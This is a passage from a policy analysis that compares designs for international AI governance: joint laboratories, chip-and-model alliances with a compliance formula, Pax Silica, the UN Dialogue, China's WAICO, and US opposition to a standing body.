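Juijn and colleagues asked for 200,000 superchips with two GPUs each, about 35 times EFAI's allowance. If EFAI's chips were H100s working at half their top speed in the 16-bit number format common in training, a year's allowance would come to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nine times the compute used to train GPT-4. That is enough for serious research and for training a capable model, but probably not one at the frontier of 2027, so the initiative's stated interest in going "beyond large language models" is sensible. Like RAISE and the gigafactories, EFAI has no authority over other developers.

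### Another competitor, or fewer

A joint laboratory that governments set up to gain independence could intensify the AI race by adding another competitor. Abecassis and colleagues urge countries to act quickly before the chance is gone, and list stronger military capabilities among the benefits. They also argue that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers, which would push companies to behave better. This might work on a small scale. But companies have little reason to copy a laboratory far behind them, and one close behind would be under pressure to hurry.

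Other proponents would reduce the number of competitors by merging them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a single civilian project that companies and countries would join gradually. He wants it to secure its chips and data centres first, then pool safety research, and only then combine members' efforts to build more capable AI and distribute the benefits. A project with a long lead would have time to stop when its safety work fell behind. To start, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then go to 3%. Members could also make pledges that take effect only once enough others have joined.

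The safety benefit comes from the laboratory's lead, so the plan depends on the strongest companies joining. It also depends on China. Brundage hopes that China would eventually take part, while Belfield would leave it out and try to reassure it. Belfield argues that an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because Washington could hardly plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing, but this may not reassure Beijing much.

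### Who controls it, and who might rob it

Brundage concedes that a badly designed joint project could concentrate power and make matters much worse. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but sharing decisions about it widely. The public would have a say in how the models behave, riskier steps would need wider approval, and randomly selected people with no stake in the project might make some of the decisions. Under ordinary voting, a country with a secret AI programme could vote to delay the joint one while its own caught up.

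Belfield's partnership has weaker checks, because allies could complain or leave but could not overrule the United States. Threatening to leave would give them little leverage once the chips and trained models were on American soil. Belfield still ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one on five of seven qualities, including safety and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, which Belfield presents as a contribution to an open debate.

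The comparison with CERN fits worst on security, because CERN publishes its work and an AI laboratory would have to guard some of its own from spies. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for AI models. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to Belfield, no AI company met level 3 in 2024. A project with many member countries gives spies more people to bribe or blackmail. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British team.

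The proponents disagree about how much protection is enough. Juijn and colleagues would keep most research open and apply levels 3 and 4 only to sensitive work, with the option of going higher later. Belfield would put American security agencies in charge and aim for levels 4 and 5. Staff would undergo intrusive vetting and might work in windowless rooms without their phones, which Belfield admits would hurt recruitment and slow research. Brundage wants level 5 from the start and would divide technical secrets among staff so that no single defector could take them all. Brundage accepts that dividing the secrets may prove unworkable, because the more a laboratory hides from its own staff, the harder it is for outsiders to trust it.

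Brundage is just as frank about bureaucracy, and suggests that the founders plan how to close the project if it fails. Brundage responds less convincingly to comparisons with the Baruch Plan, pointing out that companies, not armies, developed AI and that the supply chain for chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear weapons. Neither fact would have settled the 1946 dispute over who had to give up their advantage first.

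### The "distraction" objection

Some campaigners for an AI treaty think governments should drop the idea of a joint laboratory. Governments might accept a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but it would do little for safety because those companies would carry on as before. A pause combined with a merger of the companies would do much more, but the campaigners expect the companies to refuse, and merging rivals is far harder than founding an institute. They want governments to agree on a few prohibitions now and appoint inspectors later. In their view, safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research will not provide.

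Juijn and colleagues reject that last premise. They argue that Europe cannot count on regulation alone, because nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliable. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly supports their argument, because its halt ends only when researchers have solved the safety problem, which requires someone to do the research. Brundage adds that even a few companies and countries could improve their security and test one another's models, whether or not a full merger followed.

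Recent events are consistent with the objection but do not prove it. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026 and helped launch EFAI 23 days later. The laboratory has a budget and a starting date, while the declaration has no deadline or penalty. Since the same governments did both, the laboratory did not obviously displace anything, but they evidently find it easier to fund research than to accept limits.

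### What a monopoly would need

Of the four designs, only MAGIC would restrain developers who chose not to join it. A company could ignore the safety rules of a European or bridge-power laboratory. A company outside Belfield's partnership could also ignore its rules, at least until chipmakers stopped selling to that company, but then the partnership would be becoming a monopoly too.

To enforce the ban, MAGIC's members would need a definition of "advanced AI" that inspectors could check, which in practice means a limit on training compute like those in the nuclear-style treaties. They would need national laws against exceeding that limit and competent regulators to apply them, as under jurisdictional certification. They would also need common tests to tell a powerful narrow system from a general one. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, has outlined a plan that combines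 a joint laboratory with controls of this kind. The laboratory would host frontier training, an international agency would supervise the release of the laboratory's models, and only countries that made verifiable commitments could import large numbers of chips.

The laboratory would also need oversight, since an accident there could do as much harm as one at a company. For this reason, Scholefield and colleagues would hold an international laboratory to the same limits as everyone else.

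In such a system, inspectors, laws and chip controls enforce the rules, and the laboratory gives countries an incentive to join. A country that gives up its own frontier projects gets a share in a common one, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. That offer would appeal most to countries with no leading AI company. The United States and China would gain less, because they already have frontier projects and would have to shut down their own companies' frontier work to join.

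## An alliance that trades chips and models for compliance

The United States and its allies make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the best models. They could supply both to countries that follow common safety rules and deny them to everyone else. These chips and models already exist, whereas a joint laboratory would reward its members with a share in models it has yet to build.

### Clubs and what they withhold

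In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan studied goods that a group can share among its members and keep from outsiders, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people once the crowding outweighs the saving.

A stable climate is different, since a country benefits from it even if it does nothing about its emissions. To discourage this free-riding, William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that member countries adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, no large club lasted without the tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most of the world, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain. Governments have not tried the idea in this form. The Climate Club that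 the G7 set up in 2022 has no penalty for non-members.

AI safety resembles the climate in this respect, but chips could supply the missing penalty, because a seller can refuse to ship them.

### When compliance pays

A member has reason to comply if cheating would, on average, cost it more than it gains:

p × (A + S) > G

Here p is the chance of being caught, A is the value of the access a cheater would lose, S is the loss from any other penalties, and G is the gain from cheating, such as the lead a developer gets by skipping safety tests.

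Suppose a country could gain $10 billion by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught. Losing access to chips and models would cost it $18 billion, and other penalties would cost $5 billion. The expected cost of cheating is 0.5 × (18 + 5) = $11.5 billion, so the country complies.

Now suppose another supplier starts selling adequate chips, so losing the alliance's chips and models would cost the country only $8 billion. The expected cost of cheating falls to 0.5 × (8 + 5) = $6.5 billion, and the country gains by cheating even though the rule and the inspectors are the same. To deter cheating again, the alliance would have to raise the chance of detection above 77% or the other penalties above $12 billion.

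These figures are only illustrative, and no government could estimate its own so precisely. But the formula helps show what different agreements would need. A country gains more by breaking a ban on training than by skipping a test, so the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would need much heavier penalties than a testing rule.

The formula also assumes that members punish every cheat they catch. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect that, and each chip the alliance withholds is a lost sale for one of its own companies. If members punished only half the cheats they caught, the expected cost in the original example would drop from $11.5 billion to $5.75 billion, too little to deter anyone.

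### Four proposals

Two researchers designed alliances of this kind in 2024. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would add a trade rule to the proposed International AI Agency, and O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would combine safety rules, trade controls and aid. OpenAI proposed two looser plans in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum in a *Financial Times* article that SiliconANGLE summarised in July. On 21 September, the company published a proposal for global standards, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

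| Proposal | Who sets the rules | What a country loses if it does not comply | Could China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | The International AI Agency, probably made up of US allies | The right to import large numbers of state-of-the-art chips | It could regain access to chips by showing that it complies |
| Chips for Peace | Member states, through a central organisation | Membership, and with it frontier hardware and software | Left open |
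| Altman's forum | A US-led body of governments, independent experts and others | Access to the technology | Unclear, though OpenAI backed Chinese membership of a similar body in May |
| OpenAI's standards | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and national industry bodies | Nothing, unless a government writes the standards into law | China is not among the countries whose institutes OpenAI names |

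Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to countries that accept safeguards. The agreement would need only a few countries at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. They would begin by registering and tracking chips, and would withhold them from non-members only in the last of four phases. Stockpiling chips would not protect a country from the penalty for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

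Belfield expects the suppliers to have their own reasons to enforce the rule. Once they regulate their own developers, they will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that, like a tax haven, attracts business with lax rules. That reasoning is sound for a country that already has strict rules, but the United States, the most important supplier, has only a voluntary scheme.

O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, puts more weight on rewards. Countries that gain the most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Those members could choose from cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might take shared chips or model files and then leave the alliance. Letting members use a model on someone else's computers is safer for the alliance, because the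 owner can cut off access.

Chips for Peace would leave regulation to national governments and check their work in three ways. Experts from the central organisation would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services. O'Keefe thinks this would work best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might be much more lenient with its own AI project, or with a company its armed forces rely on.

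Altman's forum comes close to a club, because it would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". But SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question". It reports that analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if any agreement was enforceable.

OpenAI's September proposal drops the condition. The standards would cover how to measure AI's role in developing its own successors, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. Each government would decide whether to adopt them, and OpenAI explicitly rules out licences and mandatory review before release. A and S are both zero in the formula, so companies would follow the standards only if it suited them or a national law required it. The proposal is therefore more like the guidelines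 for medicines than a club. OpenAI separately promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, but there is no penalty for breaking that promise either.

China's place in OpenAI's plans is unclear. In May the company supported a US-led body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Its September proposal would build on institutes in ten countries, all of them US partners. Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that the US was exploring a hotline with China at the time. A hotline would help the two governments talk in a crisis but would not commit either to a common standard.

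### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a chip alliance. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that some observers call it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

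On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration commits them to protect two kinds of assets, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which carries the US State Department's account. One is sensitive technology that could give a hostile government a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups:

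- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in major industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure hubs for trade and industry
- security and resilience.

Neither the State Department's account nor Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions an AI safety rule, such as a duty to test models or a limit on the risk they may pose. "Security" here mainly means protecting technology and infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, calls "trustworthy systems" essential to the members' security and prosperity, but only as a statement of principle.

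If anything, Pax Silica discourages regulation. In June 2026, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI that commits them to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He also called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (both quoted in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026).

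The United States may still demand something in return for membership. By August the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). A country that complied would show loyalty to Washington, which has little to do with whether that country's AI models are safe.

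An earlier American policy came closer to trading chips for compliance. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions on advanced chips, and countries under an American arms embargo faced the tightest. Companies in the remaining countries could buy more chips if they met security requirements. Those requirements dealt with theft and smuggling rather than dangerous models, but an alliance could use the same kind of permit to require model testing. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. A government offered such a bargain would have to consider that the next American president might cancel it.

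### The two models withdrawn in June 2026

The United States has already shown that it can quickly cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both. SiliconANGLE reported that Fable 5 returned around the start of July. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the US government had approved.

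Cutting off access to models works much faster than a chip embargo, which leaves a country with the chips it already has. A hospital or bank that relies on a model in an American data centre would lose it at once. The threat in Altman's proposal is therefore practical, at least for models that people cannot download.

But customers in allied countries lost access too, and their governments had not broken any agreement, because none existed. A penalty deters cheating only if members can avoid it by complying. Let q be the chance that a member loses access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The condition for compliance then becomes

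p × ((1 − q) × A + S) > G

because a member that may lose access anyway has less to protect by behaving well. In the original example, a one-in-five chance of an arbitrary cut-off reduces the expected cost of cheating from $11.5 billion to 0.5 × (0.8 × 18 + 5) = $9.7 billion. That is less than the $10 billion gain, so the country would now cheat.

Allies that fear a cut-off also have reason to look for substitutes, which reduces A further. Seven EU countries launched their own AI laboratory in the December after the June order, but it is hard to tell how much the order changed their plans, because European proposals for such a laboratory go back to at least 2024. Britain, Japan and South Korea all signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after the order, so it did not drive every ally away. The United States could reduce allies' fear of a cut-off by agreeing in advance on the grounds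 for one, a notice period and a right of appeal. O'Keefe suggests similar procedures for export controls, to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

### Rival chips

Countries that cannot buy chips will try to smuggle them or make their own. Belfield accepts this but replies that American export controls already give China reason to do both. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that a fully Chinese supply chain was years, if not decades, away. Unlike the controls, the agreement would offer China a way to buy advanced chips again.

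The reply is weaker for countries that can buy American chips today. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent new conditions. The agreement would give them a new reason to find another supplier, and if China had chips to spare, it could sell them without safety conditions. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined it.

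The suppliers could slow this down by controlling chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. The draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It allows sales of both only to members, and only chip sales are presumed to be approved. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country had left the agreement. Tighter control of the machines would, however, keep members dependent on a few suppliers, which many of them want to escape.

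### Free models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make access to the alliance's own models less valuable. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. Alibaba's Qwen family has overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular, and many of its users are Western companies running it on American chips. A country that can get a nearly equivalent model for free will not accept inspections in exchange for an American one.

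Supporters of an alliance can answer that open models trail the best closed ones by some months, and that people still need chips to run them. The need for chips is a good reason to build the alliance around them, as Belfield and O'Keefe do, rather than around models, as Altman's forum might. A downloaded model may increase a country's demand for chips, because more people there will want to use it. But this argument applies better to a government that wants to run AI across its whole economy than to one that needs only a modest number of chips, which it could buy second-hand or through a middleman.

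The months by which open models trail closed ones also matter more for some purposes than others. A government worried about cyberattacks may give up a lot to get the best defensive tools, while a ministry that wants to translate documents can manage with last year's model.

### Rules made in Washington

A club led by one country has trouble persuading others that its rules are fair. Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse the Secure Chips Agreement, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of dividing the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Pax Silica already faces such criticism, though it has no safety rules to enforce. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, accuses Pax Silica's members of building "an exclusive small circle". Bean,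 who supports the initiative, notes that critics find it too centred on the United States.

O'Keefe would answer the complaint by opening membership to most countries that accept the rules and by letting the recipients of aid help design the scheme from the start. Belfield points out that an excluded country could buy chips again once it came into compliance. Both answers require the alliance to publish its criteria and apply them equally to friends and rivals. If it supplied a friendly country that skipped its tests while refusing a rival that had passed them, other governments would reasonably conclude that the safety rules were a pretext.

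As with jurisdictional certification, the United States would be the hardest member to bind, although the Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold machines and manufacturing that American companies need. Congress could make the country's commitment more believable by legally requiring American developers to meet the common standard. Until it does, an American-led alliance would ask other countries to accept a duty that the United States does not impose on its own companies.

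## An organisation open to every country

An alliance run from Washington leaves other governments to choose between accepting American rules and doing without American chips. An organisation open to every country would let all of them help write the rules. Two such efforts are under way, one at the United Nations and one in Shanghai, but neither has adopted a rule for frontier AI.

### The case for universal membership

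Harm from AI can cross borders, so countries that build no frontier AI are exposed to it but have no say in how developers test their models. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. It also counts 118 countries outside all existing international initiatives on AI governance. That number is probably too high now, since 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a month after the paper was published.

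Supporters of universal membership also argue that rules written by a few governments lack the consent of everyone else. This is partly a point about fairness, but it also affects enforcement. A rule against chip smuggling depends on customs officers in the countries the chips pass through, and a government that had no part in the rule has less reason to spend money on applying it. If a coalition leaves out a hundred countries, companies looking for lax rules could move to any of them.

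Access to training, computing power and trustworthy test results is the main thing a universal body could offer governments in return for accepting safety rules. Since governments tend to put capacity-building first, many would probably accept the rules more readily if they got this access.

Most countries would give up very little by joining, because they have no frontier developers to restrain. If every country had one vote, these countries could adopt rules that fell almost entirely on American and Chinese companies. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted in this way.

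### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The draft terms in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limited both to non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a large majority, over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

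The panel wrote in its first report that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel makes no recommendations, so it leaves this problem for others to solve.

Governments might take it up at the Dialogue. All 193 UN member states could attend the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, scientists and campaigners. But the Assembly designed the Dialogue for discussion, not for negotiating treaties, and gave it no new money from the regular UN budget. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use it to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with six annexes that could be negotiated separately. One annex would contain common tests for frontier models, another would provide for shared computing power for poorer regions, and a third would include templates for mutual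 recognition.

The first session did not get that far. Tanner and colleagues report that at an expert meeting later in July, several participants called it the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. They add that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly would have to extend and strengthen that mandate before the Dialogue could produce a binding rule.

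### The Call for Control and the Bridgetown summit

Some governments have asked for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carried the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
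- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The institution in the last request would handle standards and compliance, two of a coalition's three jobs. But the leaders asked only that governments "explore" it, and named no thresholds. The request to companies is also odd, because only legislatures, including those of the countries that signed, can make a test mandatory.

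The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Latin America. By 22 September, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. Some of these countries preferred other approaches. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker an agreement through the G20, and Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later.

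On 23 November the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to the Finnish transport ministry, the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, with the benefits shared more evenly. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Call, though the Call was her own president's initiative.

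That same day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline is tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the one Dialogue session due before the deadline is not meant for negotiation. Governments would first have to agree on who should draft the framework.

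### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. Ten of them were African and twelve Asian, and the others included Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November China counted 38 founding members.

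*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the founding text. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary gives no voting rule, budget or list of governing bodies, and mentions no duties for members. It therefore does not show whether China, as founder and host, will have more say than other members.

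Other accounts list mostly technical functions. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a body of mainly ex-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said in 2025 that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Neither description includes inspections or penalties.

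China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first country to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

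Chinese officials present WAICO as a remedy for unequal influence. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that AI governance is fragmented and seriously under-represents developing countries. The figures Camelli and de Mooij cite support the complaint, whatever China's motives for making it.

Critics doubt that WAICO will do much about it. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July expert meeting called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments and noted its lack of Western members. They also thought it had few African members, although ten of the first 29 were African countries. The criticism about commitments is better founded. President Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding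 nations* (2026). That is fewer than ten places a year for each of more than a hundred countries. Some participants thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models, which governments can use without joining an organisation.

WAICO is open to every country, but its membership so far is as lopsided as that of the American-led Pax Silica. Some governments avoid choosing between the two. Within four months, for example, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, joined Pax Silica and backed the Call for Control.

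### What governments have agreed on ethics

In 2021, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the widest agreement on AI ethics. China was a member at the time, but the United States was not. The recommendation opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating citizens on their behaviour. UNESCO expects members to report on their progress but cannot make them follow the recommendation.

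The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join, but the invitation is narrower than WAICO's, because the preamble refers to extending cooperation to states with the same values (Council of Europe, Greek translation, *Σύμβαση-πλαίσιο του Συμβουλίου της Ευρώπης σχετικά με την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*).

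| | UNESCO recommendation | Council of Europe convention | WAICO agreement, as China summarises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | A central value; opposes mass surveillance and social scoring | Public authorities' use of AI must be consistent with human rights | Not mentioned directly; the UN Charter's purposes include promoting them |
| State sovereignty | States may regulate data on their territory, in line with international law | Leaves out national defence and lets members exempt national security | Not mentioned directly; stresses consultation and shared benefits |
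| Human control | People remain responsible; AI should not make life-and-death decisions | Requires oversight suited to the context and risks | A "people-centered principle", with no details |
| Binding force | None | Binds states that ratify | Binds states that ratify, but the summary names no duty |

Human control is the easiest of these subjects to agree on, at least in general terms. The leaders who signed the Call for Control also said that AI must remain under human direction. But this does not settle which humans should control AI or what they may do with it.

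### A safe model and a surveillance state

Suppose a frontier model passes every test for dangerous capabilities. It will not help make a pathogen, it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and it does not try to escape its operators' control. A member government then runs it on the phone records, private messages and street-camera footage of 40 million people. Each morning the government uses the model to give the police a list of the people most likely to join a protest.

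Nobody has exceeded a training limit, so the government has not broken a nuclear-style treaty. Its regulator tested the model properly, so the government would keep its certificate under the scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. It has acted against the UNESCO recommendation, but UNESCO cannot penalise it.

The Council of Europe's convention would help only if the country had ratified it, and the government could still invoke national security to claim an exemption. Under the convention, even exempt activities must respect international human-rights law, but the members' conference that oversees it cannot impose fines.

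People in the Council's member countries have a stronger remedy in a much older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, which they can enforce in court. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because its safeguards were inadequate, but it did not prohibit bulk interception itself. Even with decades of case law, the court still has to decide which safeguards make surveillance acceptable. Members of a universal AI body would need to agree on those safeguards before the body could enforce anything.

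### Narrow safety rules or wider ethical ones

Some supporters of a coalition think it should not act in this case. They think an international body should cover only catastrophic risks, because governments with different political systems all have reason to fear them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles during the Cold War without agreeing about political prisoners. Every further clause gives some government a reason to stay out, and a country that rejects a treaty because of its surveillance rules would also escape the treaty's limits on biological and cyber risks. Ho and colleagues also want an international body to focus on global risks, whereas the police in this example are harming their own citizens.

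Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count chips, but to find out how a ministry uses a model, they would need access to its files, its software and probably its staff. The Call for Control is some evidence that a narrow approach attracts more countries. It says governments must develop and use AI in line with international law but does not mention human rights, and its signatories include several governments that human-rights organisations criticise for their surveillance.

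Opponents argue that safety without rights is not worth enforcing. A coalition that rewards members with chips and models could be supplying the surveillance system, and its certificate would make the system look respectable. Some also regard a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to remove as a catastrophe in its own right, so they do not accept that surveillance is a local matter.

Their most practical argument is that narrow safety rules depend on some rights. If an engineer knows about a secret training run in a country where the state reads every message, the police may find the engineer before the inspectors do. Promises to report accidents are also less credible where journalists and researchers cannot question the official account.

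This argument justifies a short list of rights rather than a full code of ethics. A coalition could require members to protect whistleblowers, independent evaluators and people who report incidents, because its own checks depend on them. It could also refuse to supply technology for repression, without regulating every member's domestic policing by treaty. The EU has required export licences for some surveillance tools since 2021 because they could be used for repression. A coalition's refusal would not stop a government from using a model it had downloaded.

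Wider ethical commitments could then go into a separate text, so that the safety rules would survive a dispute over them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a partial precedent. Thirty-five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made political commitments on security, trade and human rights in separate parts of one document. The Soviet authorities jailed many of the citizens who formed groups to monitor the human-rights promises, but those groups gave campaigners at home and abroad a standard to cite against the government. Such a standard is much less than an enforceable right for someone on the morning list in the surveillance example, but a safety treaty that the government refused to sign would give that person nothing.

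### The weakest acceptable rule

Critics of universal bodies object that if everyone has to agree, the most reluctant member sets the standard. The AI summits fit this pattern, since their statements became vaguer as more countries signed. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, has not produced a treaty since 1996.

Broad membership does not always weaken a treaty's rules. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with about two dozen countries and a promise to halve the use of the main chemicals. The limits became stricter as membership grew, and by 1992 the parties had agreed that rich countries would stop producing those chemicals almost entirely by 1996. Every UN member has since joined.

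The treaty's design helped in three ways. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limits bind every member. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund to do it. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

An AI organisation could copy all of this, but it would start from a harder position. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, whereas nobody has a substitute for frontier AI without its risks. If the double majority required new limits to have the support of most members and of most countries with frontier developers, the United States and China would each have a veto while they were the only two countries in the second group. The veto might persuade them to join, but either could then use it to keep the rules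 weak.

A universal body could avoid part of the problem by requiring a modest minimum of all members, such as incident reports and a ban on secret large training runs, and offering a stricter protocol to those willing to accept it. Most countries now have a stricter agreement of this kind in force with the IAEA, called an Additional Protocol, but a government with something to hide can refuse or withdraw. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

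## The case against a standing international body

Some opponents reject every design described so far. The most important is the US government, because most of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States. Other critics think companies can agree on rules faster than governments, that rivals can restrain one another with threats, or that an international regulator would be dangerous.

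### Why the US government refuses

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He wants to protect the American lead. He said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026), and he thinks whoever masters the technology first will win. He also expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and refuses to "stifle" its growth.

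The word "globalist" adds a sovereignty objection, that foreigners should not write rules for Americans. Trump closed his 2025 address to the UN General Assembly with a similar appeal, according to a UN summary, though that passage was not about AI.

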